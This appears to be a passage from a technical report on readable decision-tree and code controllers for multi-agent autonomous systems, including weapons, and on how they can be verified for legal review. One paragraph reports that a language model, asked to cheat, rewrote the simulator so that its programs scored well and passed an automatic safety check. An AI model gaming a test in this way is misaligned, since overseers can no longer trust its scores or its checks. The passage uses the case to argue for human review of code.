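A readable controller would help most with the rule on mission parameters. The rule was still in the text on the last afternoon, when Turkey added that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters that a person has authorised. A reviewer can read a frozen decision tree and confirm that no branch changes the permitted area, duration or type of target. Separate software around an opaque controller can provide much the same assurance.

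A readable controller would also help a state show that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, but only to the extent that these depend on the controller. Within the same limit, it would help show that the weapon is not covered by the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The ICRC regards that ban as a restatement of existing law, so in its view states must observe it whatever happens to the report.

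No clause requires a readable controller, but one is useful evidence in a legal review. If states agree that modifications need review, a readable controller would make them easier to compare. It would also help investigators find the cause of an unlawful attack, which would help a state hold the right people accountable.

Several other clauses do not depend on how readable the controller is. Commanders decide the limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and switching a weapon off requires a working link or a built-in mechanism. The ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering concerns the munition. Following the rule against attacking civilians and reducing bias in data both depend mostly on sensing. The December draft's call for understandable interfaces concerned what operators see, and a weapon can have a clear display whatever software it runs.

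## How readable multi-agent controllers are made and what they cost

Neither national reviews nor the UN report requires a readable controller, so engineers will build one only if it performs well enough to be worth the effort. Readable controllers often perform that well for small teams in simple simulations. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) compared small decision trees with neural networks on four tasks. The trees did about as well or better on three, and about 18 per cent worse on the fourth, in which three agents must spread out without colliding. There is much less evidence about teams of more than about ten agents, and all these results come from games and simulators.

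### Copying a network into a tree

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error. A neural network learns through many small adjustments that each change its behaviour slightly, but replacing one question near the top of a tree can change everything below it. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on training such trees, calls the task notoriously difficult and notes that Rudin ranked it first among the grand challenges of interpretable machine learning. Engineers therefore often train a network first, then train a tree to imitate it.

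The best-known way of doing this is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed mainly because software can prove things about trees more easily than about networks. VIPER needs a trained network and an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and the network chooses every action after that. It then works in rounds:

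1. Run the current controller in the simulator and record the states it visits. The current controller is the network in the opening round and the latest tree after that.
2. Look up which action the network would take in each of those states, and add the answers to a growing store of examples.
3. Draw a training set from the store, picking a state more often if a wrong action there costs more.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.

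After the last round, the engineers keep the tree that performed best. Running the tree itself during training is important because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never visit. A tree fitted only to the network's runs would have no examples to follow in those states.

The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward to expect if the network chooses the action, and the minimum is over all the actions available. For example, suppose an agent in open space can expect a reward of 10 if it acts well and 9 if it takes the worst action, while an agent close to a partner can expect 10 or 2. The weights are 1 and 8, so VIPER picks the second state eight times as often. A small tree can ask only a few questions, and the weighting makes it more likely that they concern the situation in which a mistake leads to a collision.

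Bastani and colleagues tested this on the video game Pong, using seven measurements such as the ball's position and speed instead of the raw image. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) matched the network's maximum score of 21. An earlier method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER needed 31 nodes to score as many points as the opponent and 127 to score 20, so the last point took another 642 nodes.

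Harder control problems needed much bigger trees. A tree with three nodes could balance a pole on a cart, but the tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still earned about 4 per cent less reward than the corresponding network. These are old results for single agents, but they show why the claim that a decision tree performs as well as a network means little without the tree's size.

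### From one agent to a team

The obvious way to extend VIPER to a team is to copy one agent at a time. Milani and colleagues did this in 2022 with a method called IVIPER. While IVIPER fits one agent's tree, the other agents keep their networks, and the weight for agent i becomes

wᵢ(x) = Vᵢ(x) − min Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where x is everything the agents observe between them, aᵢ is agent i's own action, over which the minimum is taken, and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions that the other agents' networks would choose. The weight is therefore the cost of agent i's worst action when its partners all play well.

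But in the finished team, each tree, having learned to work with expert networks, must work with other small trees, which make mistakes. For example, one agent's network may have learned to go straight ahead at a crossing because its partner's network always gives way. The first agent's tree copies this habit, but the partner's tree may be too small to include the rule for giving way.

Milani and colleagues also developed MAVIPER, which grows all the trees together, one level of questions at a time. Before it adds a level to one agent's tree, it fits a provisional full-size tree for each agent to predict how that agent will act. It then discards the situations in which too few agents would act correctly, since one agent's correct move achieves little if its partners get theirs wrong. MAVIPER also averages the weights over the partners' possible actions instead of assuming they act as experts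 would, and it collects its examples from teams made up entirely of trees.

The difference shows in Physical Deception, a game in which two defenders must cover two targets and an adversary does not know which is real. With MAVIPER, the defenders' trees mostly used information about different targets, so the pair split up. With IVIPER, both trees mostly used information about the real target, which left the other uncovered and made it easier for the adversary to guess which was real. Against a range of opponents, the MAVIPER defenders succeeded in about 77 per cent of episodes and the IVIPER defenders in 33 per cent. The trees were at most four decisions deep.

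Milani and colleagues report that decision trees up to six questions deep reached at least 75 per cent of the networks' performance in most settings. In these tests only one agent used a tree and the others kept their networks, so the figure is a poor guide to how well a team would perform if every agent used a tree, as a reviewer would want.

### The 2025 comparison

MAVIPER is slow, because it keeps fitting provisional trees. Chen and colleagues wanted similar coordination at a lower cost, and their method, HYDRAVIPER, gets it by changing the choice of examples. It averages the Q estimates of all the agents in a team and compares the team's best joint action with its worst:

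w(x) = V̄(x) − min Q̄(x, a)

where a is now a combination of actions, one for each member of the team, and the bars mark averages over the team. All the agents learn from the same situations, namely those in which acting together matters most, but each tree can be fitted separately with a standard algorithm. HYDRAVIPER also saves simulator runs. It collects fewer examples early on, when the trees are still poor, and when it chooses the final team it spends most of its trial runs on the promising candidates.

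Two of the four tasks were games. Cooperative Navigation had three agents and three landmarks, and in Physical Deception, two defenders used trees while the adversary used a network. The other two tasks were traffic simulations based on real roads in Cologne and Ingolstadt, in which each agent controlled the lights at one junction. Every tree was at most four questions deep, so it could have up to 16 leaves. Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and gave all three tree-making methods the same number of simulator runs.

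| Task | Agents using trees | Measure | Neural networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation | 3 | Penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Physical Deception | 2 | Reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Cologne | 3 | Queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt | 7 | Queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

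In Cooperative Navigation, no method of making trees came close to matching the networks. Chen and colleagues point out that the best controller for this game must account for every landmark and every other agent, and a very shallow tree is too small to do so. In Physical Deception and Cologne, the differences between HYDRAVIPER and the networks were within the margins of error. In Ingolstadt, the trees clearly beat the networks they had copied, with queues about 14 per cent shorter.

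One likely reason the trees outperformed the networks they copied is that HYDRAVIPER produced 100 sets of trees and kept the best, while the traffic networks had only 500 training episodes. The comparison used one set of networks, and better-trained ones might have outperformed the trees.

The savings in computing time were large:

| Task | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation | 41 minutes | 5.9 hours | 3 minutes |
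| Physical Deception | 34 minutes | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Cologne | 9.4 hours | 10.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Ingolstadt | 21.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 3.1 hours |

HYDRAVIPER took 1.8 hours in Ingolstadt with a tenth of the simulator runs and still roughly matched the networks. These times exclude training the networks, which took 60,000 episodes for each of the two games. Copying a network into a tree therefore always adds computing time, though apparently not much.

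The computation HYDRAVIPER needs rises steeply with the size of the team, because it has to compare every combination of actions. Three agents with five actions each have 125 combinations, and ten such agents have nearly ten million. The seven junctions in Ingolstadt had 1,944. When Chen and colleagues divided the junctions into two groups, the larger group had 72, the computing time fell by up to 47 per cent, and the queues hardly changed. This works if agents in different groups have little effect on one another, which is plausible for distant junctions but less so for boats that share an anchorage.

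These results bear on whether readable models must perform worse, as Kwik and Van Engers expect and Rudin denies. The traffic simulations, where the inputs are counts of waiting vehicles, support Rudin's view well. The Cooperative Navigation results support it less, though the inputs there are also meaningful measurements. The difference seems to come from how many things an agent must consider at once.

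### Training readable models directly

Engineers do not have to start from a network. A soft decision tree can learn by the same small adjustments as a network, because it replaces each yes-or-no question with a probability:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the agent's measurements, the w's and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If p is 0.7, the tree gives one branch a weight of 70 per cent and the other 30 per cent, and its output is a weighted average of all its leaves.

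*MIXRTs* (2022) applied soft trees to battles in the computer game StarCraft II, with up to ten agents on the learning side. On three of the harder maps, the trees won about 72, 84 and 85 per cent of games, compared with 74, 82 and 76 per cent for a neural-network system. These differences were smaller than the variation between training runs, so the two systems performed about equally well.

The trees are much less readable than their name suggests. Each agent combines 32 of them, each three questions deep, and each question uses a weighted combination of all the measurements. The whole system has between 20,880 and 62,736 learned numbers, depending on the map. VDN, the simplest neural system in the comparison, has fewer on six of the eight maps, although *MIXRTs* needs some of its numbers only during training. The paper concedes that combining trees sacrifices "a little bit" of interpretability,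 which seems to understate the loss, since a lawyer could not follow such a controller by hand.

Engineers can turn a soft decision tree into an ordinary one, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes for the problem of balancing a pole on a cart. The ordinary tree is a different controller, so they would have to test it again.

#### Evolved trees

Genetic search starts with a population of random trees, keeps the better ones, mixes and alters them, and repeats this for many generations. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (Genetti, 2025), evolution chooses the questions in each tree and reinforcement learning chooses the action at each leaf. *BASIL* (2025) evolves short lists of rules instead of trees.

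Crespi, Ferigo and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, evolved decision trees for a team of 12 agents in a grid game whose aim is to eliminate an opposing team of 12. When each agent had its own population of trees, the resulting teams eliminated their opponents in an average of 81 per cent of new games. When all 12 agents had to use the same questions, the average was 51 per cent. One of the ten teams with separate populations succeeded in only 1 per cent of games, so the method is not very dependable.

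Crespi and colleagues print two trees with fewer than 30 nodes each and describe in a few paragraphs how each agent behaves. They also mark a leaf where the agent's choice is effectively random, because training reached that leaf too rarely for the agent to learn a proper action. A reviewer would want to know about such a leaf.

However, the opposing team moved at random, and Crespi and colleagues did not test a neural network on the same task. Their work shows that engineers can make small trees for 12 agents, but not how much performance the trees lose.

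#### Policies written as code

A controller can also be a short computer program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists several systems in which language models write such programs, including Code as Policies, which produced Python programs for robots in 2023. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, 2025) extends the idea to multi-player games. Language models write and refine a pool of programs, and only those that perform well enough move to a permanent pool.

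Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write controllers for ten agents in two grid games. In Gathering, the agents collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of the game. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and those agents lose points by doing so while everyone benefits. The model wrote a Python function that all ten agents ran, a simulator scored it, and the model revised it three times.

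Gemini's programs for Cleanup scored much higher when the model received more detailed feedback. They averaged 1.79 when the feedback included only the agents' reward, and 2.75 when it also included measures such as how equally the agents shared the reward. Gallego's explanation is that too few cleaners and too many can produce the same low reward, so the reward alone does not show which mistake to correct.

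The programs show how much a reader can learn from good code. One of the programs for Cleanup contains this rule, in words:

```
agent 0 cleans if more than 15% of the river is dirty
agent 5 cleans if more than 20% is dirty
agent 1 cleans if more than 40% is dirty
agent 6 cleans if more than 45% is dirty
the other six agents never clean
```

A reader can easily see that the team will struggle if four cleaners are not enough, and Gallego found that the better programs used more cleaners as pollution rose. Other programs are short but harder to follow in practice. The best program for Gathering gives each agent the part of the map that it can reach before the others. That rule is easy to understand, but to predict where one agent will go next, a reader has to work out the shortest routes of all ten agents across a grid of 608 cells.

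Gallego's programs did far better than a simple learning method that stores its estimates in a table, scoring 4.59 against 0.77 in Gathering. The study did not compare them with deep neural networks, so it does not show how much performance is lost by using the programs. Each agent could also see the whole game, including the exact position of every other agent, which most real teams cannot do. Later language models may well write better programs, but a real agent would still have to rely on information from its own sensors and radio.

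Someone also has to read the code, because automatic checks can miss cheating. When Gallego asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to cheat, it wrote five programs that altered the simulator itself, for example by moving an agent directly onto an apple. All five passed the automatic safety check and a short test run. Some raised both the reward and the social measures, so good scores alone would not have exposed them.

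### Explicit legal rules around learned parts

Engineers can also combine readable and learned parts. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose a hybrid in which learned parts estimate the facts and explicit rules apply the law. They describe the system's structure but did not build or test it.

In their design, the learned parts identify the available options, predict the results of each and score them. The rules then reject any option that fails a legal test. The test for proportionality, for example, is

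H / A ≤ p

where H is the expected harm to civilians, A is the expected military advantage and p is the highest acceptable ratio. Engineers would check the learned parts statistically, each for its intended purpose, and the rules would undergo formal and legal verification.

The formula is easy to read, but its inputs are hard to interpret. H and A would come from a model trained on people's scores for possible outcomes, and the law does not set a value for p. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that commanders do not put numbers on harm or advantage, and that lawyers often call these assessments qualitative and subjective. A reviewer's approval of the formula therefore means little until someone justifies the scores and the threshold. Explicit rules are more convincing when their inputs are simple, as with a rule that keeps a boat inside a fixed area.

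For simplicity, Kwik and colleagues describe a single agent. They say the structure also works for several, provided that every function runs correctly and the tests account for all the agents. That assumes a lot, because three agents could each judge their own expected harm acceptable even though the total was excessive. To avoid this, each would need to know what the others were about to do. IVIPER's difficulties show how easily a team goes wrong when engineers train each member separately.

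### When a tree stops being readable

Researchers call a model "simulatable" if a person can work through it by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees fail this test. A person cannot do the calculation unaided, even though a computer can always list the rules that led to an action.

Printed with one node per line and 50 lines to a page, the 31-node tree for Pong fits on one page, the 127-node tree takes three, the 769-node tree takes 16, and the tree for the running robot takes almost 200. A reviewer could study three pages closely, but would probably only sample from 200 pages. That suggests a limit of around a hundred nodes for one agent, or a few hundred for a very patient reader. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues, for example, did not test whether their trees helped anyone understand the controllers.

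A tree's readability depends on the content of its questions as well as their number. Chen and colleagues print a ten-question tree for one junction in Ingolstadt, and every question is about how many vehicles are waiting to make a particular movement. The first is about traffic turning left from a side street. If few vehicles are waiting there, the tree mostly favours the main road, and if many are, it favours the side street. A traffic engineer could check this against experience. A soft tree with ten questions would be much harder to check, because each question would combine all the measurements.

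Even simple questions in a readable controller depend on inputs that someone has to prepare first. Crespi and colleagues condensed their game's raw grid into 34 measurements, such as the density of teammates in each direction, and gave the 12 agents those measurements instead of the grid. For games that supply only images, some recent systems use a neural network to find the objects before the readable controller takes over.

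The amount to read grows in proportion to the number of different controllers in a team. The seven trees for Ingolstadt have at most 217 nodes in total, or about five pages. If all the agents run the same controller, as in Gallego's games, there is only one to read. But shared controllers may perform worse. Crespi and colleagues' teams did much better when each agent had its own tree.

### How far the benchmarks resemble a real system

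The benchmarks are much simpler than anything a weapons reviewer would see. In Cooperative Navigation, the agents move on a flat surface that contains only themselves and the landmarks, and they always know exactly where the landmarks and their partners are. The guard boats in the earlier example would also have to spread out without colliding, but in currents, with imperfect radar and an unreliable radio link.

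The traffic simulations are more realistic, with real street layouts and lifelike traffic, including 4,494 vehicles during one morning rush hour in Cologne. But traffic lights don't move, their controllers select from a short list of signals every 20 seconds, and no adversary tries to make them fail. Seven junctions is also a small number, even for a traffic simulation. Chen and colleagues mention a neural system that controlled 2,510 traffic lights in simulation.

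The scores are also averages, which is a problem for legal review. A team whose average penalty is 18 per cent higher than another's may take slightly longer routes every time, or it may do well almost always and occasionally fail badly. A reviewer would worry much more about the occasional bad failures. Genetti cites a study of supply chains that concluded a readable model's weaker performance may be unacceptable where precision is critical, for example if late deliveries are expensive. A weapon's makers would have to show which mistakes became more common when they replaced the network, and they cannot learn that from the benchmark scores.

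### Interpreting the network instead

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) propose studying neural networks directly instead of replacing them with readable models. They argue that readable models are too rigid for complex tasks and large teams, often perform worse, and fail to capture behaviour that emerges when many agents interact. They also argue that copying a network into a simpler model takes a lot of resources and is hard to scale. Direct methods work on existing networks, so engineers do not have to redesign anything.

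Some of these methods measure how strongly each input affects a decision. Others identify the parts of a network that carry out a particular step, or alter its internal signals to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers have used such methods to find chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Poupart and colleagues suggest using them to work out which agents play similar roles, to monitor messages between agents and to remove dangerous behaviours without retraining. Most proposals for teams of agents are still ideas for future research.

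The objection that readable controllers take too long to make has become weaker, since HYDRAVIPER made trees for seven junctions in about three hours, and they performed better than the networks. The objection about scale is still strong, because nobody has shown that a hundred agents with different small trees can coordinate as well as a hundred networks. Poupart and colleagues could also cite *MIXRTs*, which matched neural systems with ten agents only by becoming almost as hard to read as those systems.

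The main reply is Rudin's objection, repeated in *SPOT*, that an explanation of a network may mislead people. Poupart and colleagues largely concede this. They acknowledge that some explanations are illusions, that their field lacks reliable ways to measure how good an explanation is, and that its measurements often have little predictive power. A reviewer needs to know what the weapon will do, so an explanation that does not help predict this is of limited use, however well it scales.

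Reviewers can use different approaches for different parts of a weapon. If the sensing part remains a neural network, direct methods may be the only way to look inside it. For the controllers of a small team, a tree is better evidence, because the reviewer reads the same tree that the weapon runs. If a team is too large or its task too complicated for small trees, the makers can use networks and explain them as well as they can, but the reviewer would have to rely much more on testing and on limits on use.

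## What can be predicted from a readable controller

A person can read a small decision tree and say which action it will choose for any input, and software can prove that the tree never chooses certain actions. Tests alone cannot establish either. But most of what a legal reviewer wants to predict, above all harm to civilians, also depends on the sensors, the other agents and the conditions of use, so the reviewer still needs tests.

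### How much clean test runs prove

Suppose a weapon fails in a proportion p of its runs, independently each time. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. After n clean runs, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

p ≤ 3/n, approximately

Testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If one run fails, they need about 47,000 in total. If one trial of the three guard boats took half an hour, 30,000 trials would take about 20 months of continuous testing, so most of the runs would have to take place in a simulator.

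The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that they represent the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Independence is hard to achieve because 30,000 runs in one simulator are all affected by the same simulator errors. Representativeness is even harder because nobody can draw a random sample of future missions. A boat that works perfectly in clear weather and fails every time in fog could pass 30,000 tests in clear weather. If one mission in a hundred took place in fog, the true failure rate would be 1 in 100, a hundred times the rate that the tests seemed to rule out.

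### Proofs about a single decision

With a decision tree, engineers do not have to wait for a situation to come up in a test. They can list every branch. Here is an invented tree for one guard boat:

```
Is the boat inside the permitted area?
  no  -> return to the area
  yes -> Is the other vessel closer than 200 metres?
           no  -> wait
           yes -> Has it answered the radio?
                    yes -> wait
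                    no  -> intercept
```

A reviewer can prove that the controller never chooses "intercept" outside the permitted area by checking the answers on the path to every leaf with that action. This tree has one such leaf, and its path includes a "yes" to the question about the area. The proof covers every distance, speed and radio message. A computer can do the same for a tree with thousands of leaves.

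However, this proof covers the boat's decisions but not its movement. Suppose the boat is 15 metres inside the boundary, heading out at 10 metres a second, and decides every two seconds. It will be 5 metres outside by the time it returns to the tree's first question. To prove that the boat stays inside, engineers also need a model of how it moves, and they have to analyse the model and the tree together over time.

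### Proofs over time

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues copied a network into a tree with 31 nodes that played a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree played 50 games without missing the ball, which by the 3/n rule shows only that it loses less than about 6 per cent of the time. The verification software then found a losing position. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

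Bastani and colleagues examined that case and found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor. They added a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer move there. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. After either repair, they used the software to prove that the controller never loses. The proof shows that a ball in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the game can go on forever. Each check took about five seconds.

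This bears on Wood's view that a long record of testing can replace reading the software. The controller could still fail despite a perfect test score, but it was tested in only 50 games, and 30,000 might have revealed the failure. The verifier found the failure, and reading the tree then helped people understand what had gone wrong and correct it.

The proof also needed the exact rules of the game. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their controller for the original Atari Pong never loses, because they had no model of how that game works. They expected engineers to have such models for most real robots. A model of a boat in currents and waves would be approximate, so a proof based on it would be only as reliable as that approximation.

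Verification of trees has improved a good deal since then. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, use a method that follows whole ranges of situations at once:

1. Start with a box that contains every permitted starting state, such as all positions and speeds within certain limits.
2. Cut the box along the tree's thresholds, so that the controller chooses the same action everywhere within each piece.
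3. Work out where each piece could be one step later, and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Check whether any box contains an unsafe state, and if none does, repeat from the second step.

The new boxes are often slightly too large, because they have to contain every state the system could reach. A "safe" verdict is therefore a proof, but a safe system may also get an "unsafe" verdict.

König and colleagues applied the method to the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Several of their trees earned almost the maximum reward, and the reward measured exactly what the safety rule required. Yet the software could not prove any of these trees safe for the full 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27. Some of them may still be safe, since the oversized boxes could have caused false alarms. But a reviewer who saw only the scores could not have told how many steps each tree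 had been proven safe for.

They then used the verifier's failures for training, starting half of the new practice runs in situations from which the verifier had found a path to an unsafe state. This raised the average length proved from about 64 steps to at least 93, still less than half of the 200. The method worked better on an easier problem, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, it turned a tree that had failed verification into one that provably reaches the top from every permitted starting position. This is real progress over Bastani and colleagues' proof for a pole on a cart, which covered ten steps, but the systems are still tiny, with only four measurements needed for the pole and cart.

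### Neural networks can be verified too

In the 2018 comparison, trees were much faster to analyse than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a controller's inputs can change before its action changes. This took under three seconds per case for a tree with 769 nodes. For a neural network, the best tool of the time took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four cases and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

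The behavior of small neural networks can now be predicted largely as well as that of readable controllers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The tools had to answer 186 questions about whether a network has a given property. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days to answer and others went unanswered. In 2026, three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

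The leading tools take a range of inputs and calculate upper and lower limits for every neuron. If the limits on the network's output are tight enough, the property is proved. If not, the software splits the input range into smaller ones and repeats the calculation for each. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but a weapon's controller may well be small, because its inputs are a few measurements rather than an image.

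Most of these questions concern a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes such checks as the most mature part of the field, and proofs over time as much harder to scale. A controller can be right by a small margin at every step and still end up somewhere unsafe, because small errors accumulate. Proofs over time are still sometimes possible for networks. Another part of the competition required tools to show that a network keeps a simulated small drone stable, by proving that an energy-like quantity always shrinks. Two tools settled all 80 cases, though the other tools that attempted them solved at most nine.

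*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network controller into a tree that behaves identically, then verifies the tree. Any property verified for the tree also holds for the network, which is not guaranteed when a tree only imitates the network. The tree may still be too large for a person to read, even if it suits a verifier.

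### What reading adds to a proof

Software verification proves only the properties someone thought to check, so a reviewer who reasonably asks for a proof instead of a readable controller could miss problems. For the aircraft networks, people had written down ten properties in advance. Someone would have to write such a list for a new weapon, and the rules most likely to be missing from it are the ones nobody expected. For example, verification that covered only the permitted area would miss the civilian boat with a broken radio, which someone reading the tree would probably spot.

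Software can partly make up for this by listing every situation in which a controller takes a given action. For a tree, the list is the set of leaves with that action, but for a network it takes much more work to produce. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact list for one small collision-avoidance task took 6,352 seconds. Approximate methods needed as little as 0.3 seconds but found only about 90 per cent of the situations, and on a simulated Moon landing they found about three quarters. The situations they missed could include the one a lawyer would object to. Somebody must also name the action or outcome of interest first, so the list is more useful for investigating a suspected problem than for discovering a new one.

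A lawyer can also check the verifier's answer by tracing the controller's single path to "intercept" by hand. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winning tool made only one such error and gave 3,164 correct answers, but a reviewer who relies on one proof cannot tell whether that proof is wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to supply proofs that other software can check.

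These benefits require a tree that people can read. Chen and colleagues note that experts or automated processes can easily verify a tree's rules, but only automated processes handle a large tree well. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) have about 1,800 leaves per agent. Printed at 50 nodes to a page, each tree would fill about 72 pages. Farooq and Iqbal sensibly suggest that auditors extract the sections of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collisions, but people would then again read only about problems that somebody already suspected.

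### When the label is wrong

Everything so far concerns what a controller does with its inputs. Suppose a weapon's sensors scan 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military. The classifier recognises 95 per cent of the military objects and correctly dismisses 98 per cent of the civilian ones.

| | Labelled military | Labelled civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilian | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |
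| Total | about 39 | about 961 | 1,000 |

About half of the objects labelled military are civilian. A controller with the rule "engage only military objects" would be readable, and a verifier could prove that it engages only objects labelled military, but about half of its targets would still be civilian.

The share of "military" labels that are wrong depends heavily on the surroundings. It would be about 2 per cent if 500 of the 1,000 objects were military, and about 91 per cent if two were. The classifier and controller are the same in both cases, so a reviewer cannot calculate this share without knowing how many civilians will be where the weapon operates.

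A readable controller can reduce the problem, for example by requiring two separate looks before it engages. If the errors on the two looks were independent, the 20 or so false labels would fall to about 0.4, but the controller would miss one more military object. A reviewer could see the rule and prove that the controller always follows it. But the errors would probably not be independent. A fishing boat that resembles a patrol boat on the first look will usually resemble one on the second, and the tree does not show how often that happens.

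Verification of the classifier lags well behind verification of controllers. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as ships and trucks, and gets 83.5 per cent of them right. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, software could prove that the network still gets the answer right if every pixel changes by up to 2 of its 255 levels of brightness. The software ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels got 57.2 per cent of the pictures right, and software could prove that its answer stays right under such changes for 35.5 per cent.

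Another benchmark in the competition involves a robot's camera indoors. The best tools proved that the label stays correct in 93 of 100 cases, but only for tiny camera movements, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. All these proofs start from a picture whose correct label is already known. They show that small changes do not alter the classifier's label, but they cannot show that it will correctly label a ship it has not encountered before.

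### Several readable controllers together

Simple rules can produce group behaviour that no single rule describes. Suppose the three guard boats approach the same buoy from three sides, and each boat's tree has a rule to wait for any boat ahead on its right. Every boat then has another on its right, so all three wait indefinitely, even though each tree looks cautious and correct when read by itself.

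The Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970, is an extreme case of a simple rule whose results are hard to predict. Each square on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive, and the whole rule fits in two sentences. Yet on an unlimited grid, no general method can determine whether a given pattern will ever die out. A mission with a time limit is easier to predict, because a computer can always simulate it to the end from given starting conditions. The difficulty is the number of possible starting conditions and of events that could occur during the mission.

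Ten agents, each controlled by a tree with 32 leaves, have 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of leaves. Checking them all at a million a second would take more than 35 years. These trees are small, since Milani and colleagues allowed up to 64 leaves. But such totals can overstate the work, because most of the combinations never occur. Farooq and Iqbal's model of two drones had nearly 9 × 10¹⁵ conceivable states, but the rules of movement made only about 160,000 of them reachable. Verification software can easily handle that many.

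Farooq and Iqbal trained neural networks to control drones that move on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, exchange short messages and try to reach three fixed targets within 200 steps. They then copied the networks into trees and checked 18 properties of a team of five drones. The team met 16 of them. The estimated chance of a collision during a mission was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent, and the chance that the drones would block one another was 0.8 per cent. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

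In about 69 per cent of missions, the drones divided the space between them, so that some were much closer to a target than others. Nobody could have read this behaviour in the trees, which have no explicit rule for assigning such roles. It arose because each drone reacted to its nearest target and to the drones around it. Farooq and Iqbal had wanted more of this behaviour, but a harmful pattern could arise in the same way.

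To avoid a model of the whole team, they examined the drones in pairs. The chance that any two drones collide cannot be more than the sum of the chances for each pair:

P(any collision) ≤ P(1 hits 2) + P(1 hits 3) + P(2 hits 3) + …

Five drones form 10 pairs, seven form 21 and ten form 45. If each pair has a 0.03 per cent chance of colliding, the upper limit on the chance of any collision among ten drones is 45 × 0.03, or 1.35 per cent. With a limit that high, the software can no longer show that the team is safe enough, even though every pair is. The true figure may be lower. For three drones, where it was feasible to model the whole team, adding up the pairs gave 0.12 per cent and modelling the team directly gave 0.10 per cent.

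The figures for each pair are estimates, because a pair's behaviour depends on its neighbours, which Farooq and Iqbal modelled from 1,000 simulated missions. They allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. The estimated total for seven drones is 0.41 per cent, but if all 21 pairs were underestimated by that much, the total would be about 2.1 per cent, twice the limit. Farooq and Iqbal state that it would stay well below 1 per cent even then, which their own figures contradict. Such a run of errors is unlikely, but a proof is supposed to exclude worst cases of this kind.

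The trees also don't fully predict the drones' behaviour, because the drones run on the networks. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time. Over 200 steps, the remaining 2.1 per cent amounts to about four disagreements per drone, any of which could in principle cause a collision. The mathematical guarantee for the networks is therefore worthless, because it only limits the chance of a collision to at most 420 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal ran 10,000 simulated missions with the networks and found collisions in 0.2 per cent of them. This is good evidence, but it comes from testing. If the drones ran the trees, only the uncertainty about the neighbours would remain.

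Other software follows several agents together. *Verse* (2026) describes a tool that builds up the possible courses of a scenario, alternating between sudden mode changes and continuous movement, and checks whether any of them reaches an unsafe state. Marzari and colleagues still list the verification of learned teams as an open problem. They ask when checking each agent separately is enough, and nobody has a general answer. The three waiting boats show why it sometimes isn't, however readable the controllers are.

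### Conditions unlike those of training

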